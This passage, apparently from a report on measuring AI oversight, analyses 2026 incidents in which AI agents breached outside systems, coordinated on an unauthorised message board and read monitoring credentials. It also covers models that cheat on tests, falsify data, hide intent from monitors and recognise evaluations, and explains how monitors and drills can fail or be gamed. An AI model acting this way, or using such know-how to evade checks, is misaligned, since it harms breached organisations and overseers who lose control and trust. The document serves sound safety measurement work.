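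The information did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. Yet an internal team had seen message-board activity in May, and on-call staff had linked the June alert to it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary by the think tank IAPS, notes media reports that OpenAI had received warnings about its training approach.

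The June alert looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. The agents were taking a hacking test, where probing a network is normal, and Infobae reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI thought the activity was part of the evaluation. Outsiders can't judge how informative the alert was unless OpenAI discloses how many similar alerts it received during tests that ended harmlessly.

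OpenAI later found a more promising indicator in its training records. In a run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and unauthorised communication between them also rose. Rates measured within one training run are easier to interpret than a list of incidents. But OpenAI calculated these rates only after the attack, using monitors it had improved once it knew what to look for. It is not known whether the earlier monitors would have shown the same rise, or how often such a rise occurs in runs that are not followed by an incident.

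### Turning counts into rates

The Hugging Face attack can be counted as one incident, roughly 700 agents or about 17,600 actions. Converting any of these counts to a rate requires dividing it by the number of opportunities for the same thing to happen.

AISI's tests have a usable denominator. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so the observed rate p is 8.2%. With n runs and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

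[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

= (0.0977 ± 0.0512) / 1.0315

= 4.5% to 14.4%

If the true rate doubled to 16.4%, AISI would need about 250 runs before the change and 250 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

The interval also applies only to the mix of models AISI tested, with internet access on and the developers' safety classifiers off. According to IST's summary, Claude Mythos 5 took 15 of the 17 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A second round with a larger share of Mythos 5 runs could produce a higher rate even if neither model had changed.

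The mix of tasks matters too. Before the Hugging Face attack, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

If this ratio held for misconduct in general, a test with twice as many unsolved tasks would have nearly twice the incident rate. An operator who wants to track change should keep a fixed set of tasks or report hard and easy tasks separately.

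Incident rates can depend heavily on which runs and events are counted. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. IST counts six in which Claude breached an outside organisation, or 4.3 per 100,000. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times higher, mostly because AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose and counted unsanctioned actions, while Anthropic counted breaches of organisations' production systems.

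A later headline in The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, implies a much lower rate. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but four in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500, presumably because most of the added transcripts were from work with little chance of a breach.

The six runs weren't independent either. Four involved Claude Opus 4.7 attacking the same company's website, and all six took place in evaluations built by one outside partner, Irregular. If Irregular's evaluations accounted for 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, the rate would be 0.6% in those and zero in the rest, so an average over all the runs wouldn't be accurate for either group.

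### What zero failures can show

A clean record sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives a 5% chance of a clean record is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would produce 3,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure among the 1,000 would raise the upper bound to about 0.47%.

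The same calculation shows how many runs it takes to confirm that a repair has worked. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet conditions before they run pre-release models without safeguards. If the previous rate was exactly six in 141,006, Anthropic would need about 70,000 comparable runs without a breach to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen.

Both calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand copies of one easy test provide far less information than a thousand varied ones. An agent that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested could pass any number of tests.

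### Counts that rise without any rise in risk

The number of publicly known incidents is the number that happen, multiplied by the share detected and the share of those reported. Suppose a company's AI agents cause 100 incidents each year. If the company detects 20% of them and publishes half of those, the public sees 10. If it later detects 60% and publishes 80% of those, the public sees 48, even though the agents have behaved no worse.

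Both shares changed in 2026. The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to carry out a review, which found older breaches. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by 2 October. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) adds that the company was analysing about 50 petabytes of data and considered the Hugging Face attack the most severe case it had found. The larger number of known incidents is evidence that earlier counts were too low, but it doesn't show that the rate of incidents was rising.

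The opposite error is just as likely when companies withhold reports. California's complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. If that is correct, the public record covered at most a third of the known cases. The complaint also uses "loss of control" broadly. IBTimes UK points out that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and many of the cases may have been escapes that people could easily reverse.

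A company can compare incidents across two periods by rescanning old transcripts with its current detector, if it has kept them. To estimate how many incidents the detector misses, the company can hide staged incidents among real transcripts. If the scan finds 30 of 50 staged incidents, its detection rate is about 60%, so finding 12 real incidents suggests that about 20 occurred. This works only if the staged incidents are as hard to find as the real ones.

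Two independent scans offer another check. If one finds 12 incidents, the other finds 10, and six appear in both, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two scans found 16 different incidents between them, so about four remain undiscovered. This estimate will be too low if both scans tend to miss the same kind of incident.

### Whether small failures share a cause with large ones

Even an accurate rate of small failures can be a poor predictor of large ones. In 2005, a tower at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled, leading to an explosion that killed 15 workers. Precautions against slips and falls don't prevent this kind of accident, but an independent panel later found that BP had treated falling personal injury rates at its US refineries as evidence that the plants were safe from major accidents.

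The 2026 incidents raise the same doubt. IST found that in all of them some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was some route to the internet. The Next Web describes Anthropic's four breaches as a problem in the supply of evaluations rather than four separate failures by models. A company could remove those three conditions and see its incidents fall to zero while its models remained just as prone to attempt unauthorised actions.

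The reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 in one of the breaches suggests that the model was part of the cause. According to IST, the model recognised that its plan would be an actual attack if the internet was real, then decided that the environment was staged and went ahead. Better isolation would have prevented the harm but would not have changed that decision. A model with broad permissions could make the same mistake in ordinary use without a sandbox.

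Recording which safeguards failed and which held can make precursors more informative. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this for reactors since 1979. For each event, its analysts estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong, and count the event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million.

A rough version for an AI agent would multiply the rates at which successive safeguards fail. Suppose agents attempt an unauthorised action in 8% of runs, containment fails in 1% of those cases, and detection comes too late in 10% of the cases where containment fails. The probability of an uncontrolled action is then

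0.08 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.00008

or 80 in a million runs. The company can estimate each rate from failures that are much more common than the final outcome.

The last two rates may be linked, however, because an agent that can defeat containment may also be able to defeat detection. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's monitoring tool. If detection came too late in 90% of the cases where containment failed, the result would be 720 in a million, nine times higher. A company therefore has to measure detection in the runs where containment failed, and it may have only a handful of those.

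## Recalibrating when training or deployment moves the boundary

A company may need months to collect enough drills, incidents or queue readings for a reliable baseline. By then it may have replaced the model, given the agent new tools or doubled its reviewers' workload. Any of these changes can cause a boundary shift, meaning oversight fails at a different point and the old readings no longer show how far away that point is.

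### Two ways to use up a margin

The margin m is the boundary B minus the present state S:

m = B − S

Suppose a company measures the work its agent creates for human reviewers as a share of the workload at which they first missed a deadline in the last round of drills. The boundary is then 1.00, and a workload of 0.60 today leaves a margin of 0.40. The boundary could fall gradually as reviewers lose skill, or suddenly if a new release proposes actions that take longer to check.

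| What happens | Calculation | Time left | Time left to begin a 12-week response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rises by 0.02 a week | 0.40 / 0.02 | 20 weeks | 8 weeks |
| The boundary also falls by 0.01 a week | 0.40 / 0.03 | 13.3 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| A release instead lowers the boundary by 0.15 at once | 0.25 / 0.02 | 12.5 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
| The release and the gradual fall both happen | 0.25 / 0.03 | 8.3 weeks | None |

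An operator who tracks only the workload sees the same rise of 0.02 a week in all four cases. If the gradual fall in the boundary is the only change, reviewers start missing deadlines when the workload reaches 0.87. An operator still using the old boundary of 1.00 would think nearly seven weeks were left, and only repeating the drills would reveal the error.

### Changes to the system

Further training can change what an agent tries to do as well as how capable it is. In the fine-tuning experiments, some models became misaligned within a few dozen training steps. Replacing the model can also move the point of failure. In the object-moving puzzle, agents lost track at 10 to 19 items, depending on the model.

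New tools and permissions can shorten the time before harm becomes irreversible. In the payment example, revocation took 20 minutes and payments cleared in 30, which left 10 minutes to spare. If the company connects the agent to a network that clears payments in 10 minutes, the same revocation comes 10 minutes too late, even though neither the model nor the staff has changed.

Memory lets an agent carry information or access from one task to the next, so restarting the agent may not return it to a safe state. A shared message board can have the same effect, and OpenAI's agents quickly recreated theirs after the July outage.

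Running more copies makes it more likely that at least one will escape a stop order. If ten agents each order an unauthorised payment, and each has an independent 1 in 20 chance of being revoked too late, the chance that at least one payment gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A boundary measured on one agent therefore doesn't apply to a group. The incidents of 2026 suggest that all these changes matter, but several were present at once, so the incidents don't show how far each one moves the boundary.

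### Changes to the overseers

The evidence on workload is better. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

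| Measure | Change by April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pull requests | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 2.0 times as many |
| Share with any human review | From 89% to 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | From about 39% to 21% |
| Share with automated review | From about 19% to 84% |
| Share that reverse an earlier change | Slightly lower |

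The number of pull requests without human review grew more than the fall in the reviewed share suggests, because the total also grew. If the 89% figure for early 2025 is right, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and 99 of those 310 had no human review, nine times as many. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

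The company was not reversing a larger share of its code changes, so an operator who watched only the results would have seen nothing wrong. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reversals miss many defects. A stable reversal rate also doesn't show that reviewers could still catch a harmful change, because there may have been few to catch. The study covers one company that promoted AI heavily, and it measures code review, not how fast people could stop an agent.

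Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a different pattern in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of ordinary contributors' changes that had no detectable AI use, as in early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers wrote only 46% as many comments per thousand lines on those changes, and 36% as many on changes with detectable AI use. Regular contributors typically submitted nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may have written about as many comments as before, but over more code. Cleaner code could also explain part of the fall. A company that tracked only the share of changes reviewed would have missed the drop in comments per thousand lines.

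Coverage did fall for 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but later reviewed fewer than 30%, or about 40% counting only projects that were active throughout.

Reviewers can also lose skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how often staff intervene in agents' work, but these don't measure skill, because people can react to an agent's failures without understanding the code it writes.

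Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring understanding directly with comprehension audits. Independent experts would question the people responsible for a piece of work, who must explain it without AI help. If 25% of all work would fail such an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method has no record of real use yet, so nobody knows what pass mark would keep oversight effective.

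Overseers also need the authority to act on what they understand. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat both understanding and authority as conditions for being able to intervene, and warn that people can be responsible for preventing harm without the power to do so. In the payment example with 10 minutes to spare, a new rule requiring a manager to approve each revocation would use up the margin whenever the manager took longer than 10 minutes to reply.

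Replacing an automated monitor can also move the boundary. In the worked example based on the oversight games, the company had a margin of 58 points. Switching to a cheaper Guard that was 60 points worse at oversight would reduce the margin to −2, even though the system being overseen had not changed. At the software company, He and colleagues could measure how many changes the AI reviewers covered, but not how many serious faults they missed.

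### When change outruns adaptation

A system can also fail because conditions change faster than it can adapt, even if it could cope with each of those conditions given enough time. Researchers call this rate-induced tipping. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, illustrate it with a system whose state x depends on an outside condition p that rises at a steady rate r:

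dx/dt = (x + p)² − μ

Here μ is a positive constant. For any fixed p, the system has a stable resting state at x = −√μ − p, which moves as p changes. Let y = x + p, so that y measures the system's position relative to the moving conditions. Then

dy/dt = y² − μ + r

If a tester holds p fixed, then r = 0 and the equation matches the fold example except for the sign of y, so the recovery rate is again 2√μ. This rate is the same at every value of p, so a tester who tries one fixed setting after another always gets the same healthy result.

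While p is rising, the resting state is y = −√(μ − r) and the recovery rate is 2√(μ − r). When r reaches μ, the recovery rate is zero, and above μ there is no resting state at all. The reason is that the system moves back towards its fixed-setting resting state at a speed of μ − y², which is never more than μ, so it can't keep up with anything faster. With μ = 1:

| Rate of change r | Recovery rate at fixed settings | Recovery rate during the change | Lag behind the fixed-setting resting state |
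|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Above 1 | 2 | No resting state | Keeps growing |

Short bursts are less dangerous than sustained change. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) studies the same system with μ = 1, but with change that speeds up and then slows down. For the total change used in that study, the system tips without noise only if the peak rate exceeds 3, which is three times the limit for steady change.

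They compare the system to a particle in a well that moves sideways without getting shallower. With added noise, AC1 had only just started to rise when the change was fastest, and variance rose later still. Both gave some warning before the most likely time of escape, which came after the fastest change.

Later results are mixed on how useful such rises are. *Dynamical Stability Indicator based on Autoregressive Moving-Average Models* (2022) also reports that AC1 and variance rose before a rate-induced collapse in a simple model of Atlantic currents, although this depends on when one dates the collapse. But *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) found that both measures rose in simulations whether or not the system tipped.

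Nathaniel and colleagues had more success with a model that includes the changing outside conditions. They tracked the fitted model's error in describing the system's movement. This error rose much more in runs that tipped, because the system wasn't keeping up with its moving resting state. Other kinds of mismatch can also raise the error, so a high value doesn't prove that the system is falling behind.

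Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, simulated the Atlantic currents under a pulse of fresh water that rose for 100 years, stayed level for 300 and then declined. The recovery rate was no better than a coin toss at distinguishing runs that collapsed from runs that survived. The distance to the point beyond which the currents would collapse under the rest of the pulse was a better indicator. It was no better than chance when the fresh water stopped rising, but was informative by 100 years before the decline began. But calculating this distance requires equations for the system and knowledge of how conditions will change. A developer sets its own release schedule, so it knows some of the future changes, but it has no equations describing its overseers.

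Applying rate-induced tipping to oversight assumes that overseers can adapt only so fast, that falling too far behind makes it harder to catch up, and that they would catch up if releases stopped soon enough. In ecosystems, adaptation includes rapid evolution and gene transfer, according to *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (2023). For overseers, it would mean learning how each new version behaves and updating the monitors.

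Suppose a team needs four weeks to check each version of an agent and a new version arrives every three weeks. The team falls one version further behind every 12 weeks, even if it passes every drill on the versions it has checked. This is only a backlog, and a pause in releases would clear it. It would become rate-induced tipping if the backlog also reduced the team's ability to catch up, for example because reviewers who approve code without reading it forget how to read it. Shen and Tamkin's results make that plausible, but they don't provide a value of μ for any team.

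### A recalibration procedure

Every baseline should come with a record of the version it describes. The record has to cover the model, its instructions, tools, permissions, memory and number of copies, as well as the monitors, staffing levels and who may order a stop. The whole combination matters because the drone tests showed that the same damage can produce different AC1 readings under different controllers. The records should begin when staff first use a model internally because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, recent high-profile incidents involved models that had not reached the public.

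When a new version is ready, the company should run it alongside the old one, with the same staff and randomly assigned tasks. Suppose 2% of the old version's stop drills failed last year, and this month 5% fail with the old version and 9% with the new one. The old version hasn't changed, so unless the rise from 2% to 5% is chance, it must come from the overseers or their working conditions. The other four points come from the new version. If the company had tested only the new version, it would have attributed all seven points to the release.

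Distinguishing 5% from 9% at the usual 5% significance and 80% power takes about 630 drills with each version, so the company would have to automate most of them. With fewer drills, it could detect only larger shifts.

The company should also repeat its disturbance tests under deployment conditions, with the usual workload and staff and the agent's real permissions. These tests take hours, while passive monitoring may be too slow. The review queue needed 32 days of readings, and a company with a release every four weeks would replace the agent before collecting them.

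A company should run some tests during releases. Suppose the queue recovers at 0.50 per hour during a freeze and 0.25 per hour in a release week, a ratio of one half. In Ashwin and colleagues' model, the square of this ratio equals 1 − r/μ, so the rate of change, r, would be 75% of μ, the maximum the team could follow. The company should check that the model fits its team before relying on that figure, because release weeks may also bring more work. Even so, the slower recovery would be a reason to test again before speeding up releases.

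Many workplaces also have a regular weekly cycle. To account for cycles, Suerhoff and colleagues calculate AC1 and variance within each one, then look for a trend from one cycle to the next. For a review queue, this would mean comparing Monday mornings with earlier Monday mornings, not with Friday afternoons.

If the unchanged old version no longer reproduces its baseline, the company should discard that baseline. If the old version still reproduces it but the new version gives different readings, the baseline remains valid for the old version and the new one needs its own. The company should accept a new baseline as healthy only after the new version passes its stop drills, because otherwise it could record a weakened system as normal. Until it does, control of the new version is unverified, and the company should limit its permissions.

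### How a rolling baseline hides slow change

An operator could avoid these decisions by comparing each week's reading with the average of the previous four weeks. Such a baseline updates itself, but it also absorbs slow deterioration. Suppose the time needed to revoke an agent's access starts at 20 minutes and grows by 1% a week, and an alarm sounds when a reading is more than 5% above the rolling average. The ratio of each reading to that average is

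4 / (1.01^−1 + 1.01^−2 + 1.01^−3 + 1.01^−4) = 1.025

Every reading is therefore only 2.5% above the average, so the alarm never sounds. The revocation time grows by 22% in 20 weeks, to 24.4 minutes, and passes the 30-minute payment deadline in week 41. An alarm with the same 5% threshold and a fixed baseline would have sounded in week 5.

The rolling alarm misses any steady growth below about 2% a week. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests per reviewer doubled in a little over a year, an average of about 1.2% a week. If that growth had been steady, the alarm would have missed it. A rolling baseline is still useful for catching sudden jumps.

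Resetting a fixed baseline at every release creates the same problem. If eight successive releases each take 3% longer to stop than the one before, all of them pass a 5% check, but the last takes 27% longer than the original. The company should compare each release with both its predecessor and the original accepted version. If it can no longer run the original, it can multiply the ratios from successive side-by-side tests, but the errors accumulate. If each ratio has an independent error of 2%, the product of eight has an error of nearly 6%.

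### Which indicators still work after a shift

The table shows whether repeating each measurement after a shift could reveal a loss of margin. "New baseline" means the shift can change the readings even if the margin stays the same. These entries follow from how each indicator works, not from a trial.

| Indicator | New model version | New tools, permissions or memory | More copies or more work | Change in overseers |
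|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop drills timed against the deadline | Can show it | Can show it | Can show it | Can show it |
| Capability gap from oversight games | Can show it | Can miss it | Can miss it | Can show a weaker monitor, but not less skilled staff |
| Combined behavioural risk score | Can show it | Can miss it unless the tasks include the new access | Can miss it | Can miss it |
| Straight-line forecast of time left | New baseline | New baseline | New baseline | New baseline |
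| AC1 and variance of the review queue | New baseline | New baseline | New baseline | Can show it if the change is gradual |
| Recovery of the review queue after a measured push | Can miss disobedience | Can miss faster harm | Can show it | Can show it |
| Incidents per run | Can show it with the same tasks and detector | New baseline | New baseline | New baseline if detection changes |
| Share of work with written human comments | Can miss it | Can miss it | Can show it | Can show less checking, but not less skill |

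Stop drills measure the margin directly, so they can reveal all four kinds of shift, but only if they match the new deployment. If staff can stop one agent in time during a drill, that doesn't show they could stop 700.

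## Checking whether the system behaves differently when measured

A stop drill is informative only if the agent responds to it as it would to a real order to stop. An agent that recognised drills could obey every one and still resist a real order. An indicator can fail to reveal a problem for three reasons. The system may recognise the test. Its developer may have used the indicator in training, which improved the reading more than the behaviour. Or the system's abilities may exceed the range that the test can measure.

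### Recognising a test

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. A month later, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on staged scenarios involving blackmail, murder and financial crime. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that the model had often written that it was being tested.

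OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains more recent measurements of Astra, a model released that September. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, cut each conversation off before the last turn, and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new ending while another model simulated the software tools. Apollo tested Astra separately in staged scenarios. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the summary *Evaluation Awareness* gives a figure based on the model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning.

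| Model | Setting | Share of runs showing evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Several OpenAI models | Original coding work | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulation of that work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation of that work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
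| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's behavioural audit | About 29% |

The figures based on written reasoning are best read as minimums, because a model can recognise a test without writing so.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, fewer tests count as evidence. If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if it recognised half of the tests and always behaved well when it did, only the other 500 are informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 0.6%. If it recognised 99%, only ten are informative and the limit is 26%. These figures assume that the model is equally likely to recognise any test. In practice, extreme scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise, which would make the evidence weakest for the behaviour that matters most.

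In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra showed high evaluation awareness and the testing lasted only three days.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking tests in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are simulated, the test overstates the danger. But Claude Mythos 5 wrongly reached the same conclusion about a real target, so a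 model's belief that a target is fake provides little reassurance.

A developer can test whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test by suppressing the internal signals associated with that recognition and repeating the tests. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, with limited effects elsewhere, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic points out that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots misuse. Suppressing that question may therefore have removed a useful habit, so the increase doesn't prove that the model had been faking good behavior. The small size of the increase is only partly reassuring, because the suppression reduced what the model wrote about being tested more than it reduced the model's unwritten awareness.

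### Training against an indicator

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, and a monitor detects the misbehaviour in 8% of runs and misses it in the other 2%. The developer penalises the model whenever the monitor flags a run, and the share of runs flagged falls from 8% to 0.8%. If the model now behaves well in the 7.2% of runs that are no longer flagged, it misbehaves in 2.8% of runs. If it still misbehaves in half of that 7.2%, but in ways the monitor can't detect, the true rate is 6.4%. The monitor flags 0.8% of runs in both cases, so the flag rate no longer shows how much the model has improved.

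In 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker found that when they penalised a model for revealing in its written reasoning that it intended to cheat, the model learned to hide its intention and still cheated at a significant rate.

A sharp improvement in a model's measured behaviour is hard to interpret. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found this reassuring in one respect, because a developer that catches these faults would probably also catch worse ones. But METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot determine whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

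### The monitorability of written reasoning

Astra, released ten weeks later, showed far fewer faults in OpenAI's tests but was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

To measure monitorability, OpenAI has a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first one did. The monitor sees only the written reasoning, only the actions, or everything. Its score depends on how often it detects real cases and how often it clears innocent ones. If the score is the product of the two rates, a monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores zero. Astra generally scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor saw the reasoning or everything, but higher when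 it saw only the actions. Most of the decline came from Astra's shorter, less informative reasoning.

OpenAI also measures how well a model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing only in lower case. It describes success at this as a possible early-warning sign that models are getting better at shaping or hiding their reasoning. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (roughly word fragments), Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%.

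The most worrying results come mainly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text. In one set of sabotage tests, a specialised monitor with full visibility missed almost nothing, but the company's production monitor sometimes ranked such cases too low to page its security team. According to METR's *Updates*, staff from METR and Redwood Research finished three weeks of testing OpenAI's internal monitoring in October and reported several new vulnerabilities.

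OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the written reasoning during training, and it is still investigating why Astra's control increased. If that is right, a monitor can lose sensitivity even when nobody trains against it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". OpenAI says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways of demonstrating alignment, but its system card gives no figure for that limit.

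### Exceeding the range of the test

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a model's abilities can exceed the range a test can measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time, by fitting a curve of success rate against task length. GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the tests or broke their rules, and METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The time horizon estimate therefore depends on how METR scores those attempts.

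| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate of the model's ability is about 24 times the lowest, depending on how cheating is counted. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success overstates its ability if it could not. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the two higher estimates are extrapolated well beyond the longest task.

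The standard estimate roughly matched that of the older Claude Opus 4.6, so an operator who tracked only that number would have seen no increase. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

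A test of safe behaviour can also become too easy to show differences between models. OpenAI has dropped two older tests of whether a model obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, because recent models score close to the maximum. Such a test can still reveal a large deterioration, but it can't distinguish a model that barely passes from one that would pass a much harder test.

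### Examining the assumptions behind a reassuring result

A safety case sets out the argument that a system is safe enough to use, with evidence for each step. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that a misaligned model could covertly cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind tested the model, found that it lacked the necessary abilities, and concluded that it could not cause such harm.

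*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers separated the test results from the assumptions that turn those results into a claim about safety, and looked for a counterexample to each assumption.

DeepMind's case for requiring expert stealth assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither required stealth. The CrowdStrike case is stronger because the Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold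 for severe harm. Both cases show that ordinary controls can let a single harmful change through, but because they were accidents, they don't show that a person could do the same on purpose without being stopped.

The reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the dangerous abilities in deployment. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and the range of tests was narrow. The case also lacked details of the tools or memory the model would have in use. It included no description of what observation would invalidate it, although developers are working to improve some of the abilities it relies on the model lacking.

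DeepMind had listed several weaknesses in its argument but expected it to hold in the near future. It clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft. The main text of the review contains no reply to the criticisms. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and the tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone.

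### Checks an assessor can apply

An assessor should compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in deployment, using the same detector and similar tasks. OpenAI's simulation comes close to such a comparison. OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs, and it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Serious misbehaviour was rare, with 34 flags for Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between tests and deployment as large as the one between these two rates, an assessor would need about 30,000 tasks from each setting.

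An easier check is to split the results by whether the models showed awareness of being tested. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had written about being tested, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. The awareness that the models wrote down therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness they didn't mention still could.

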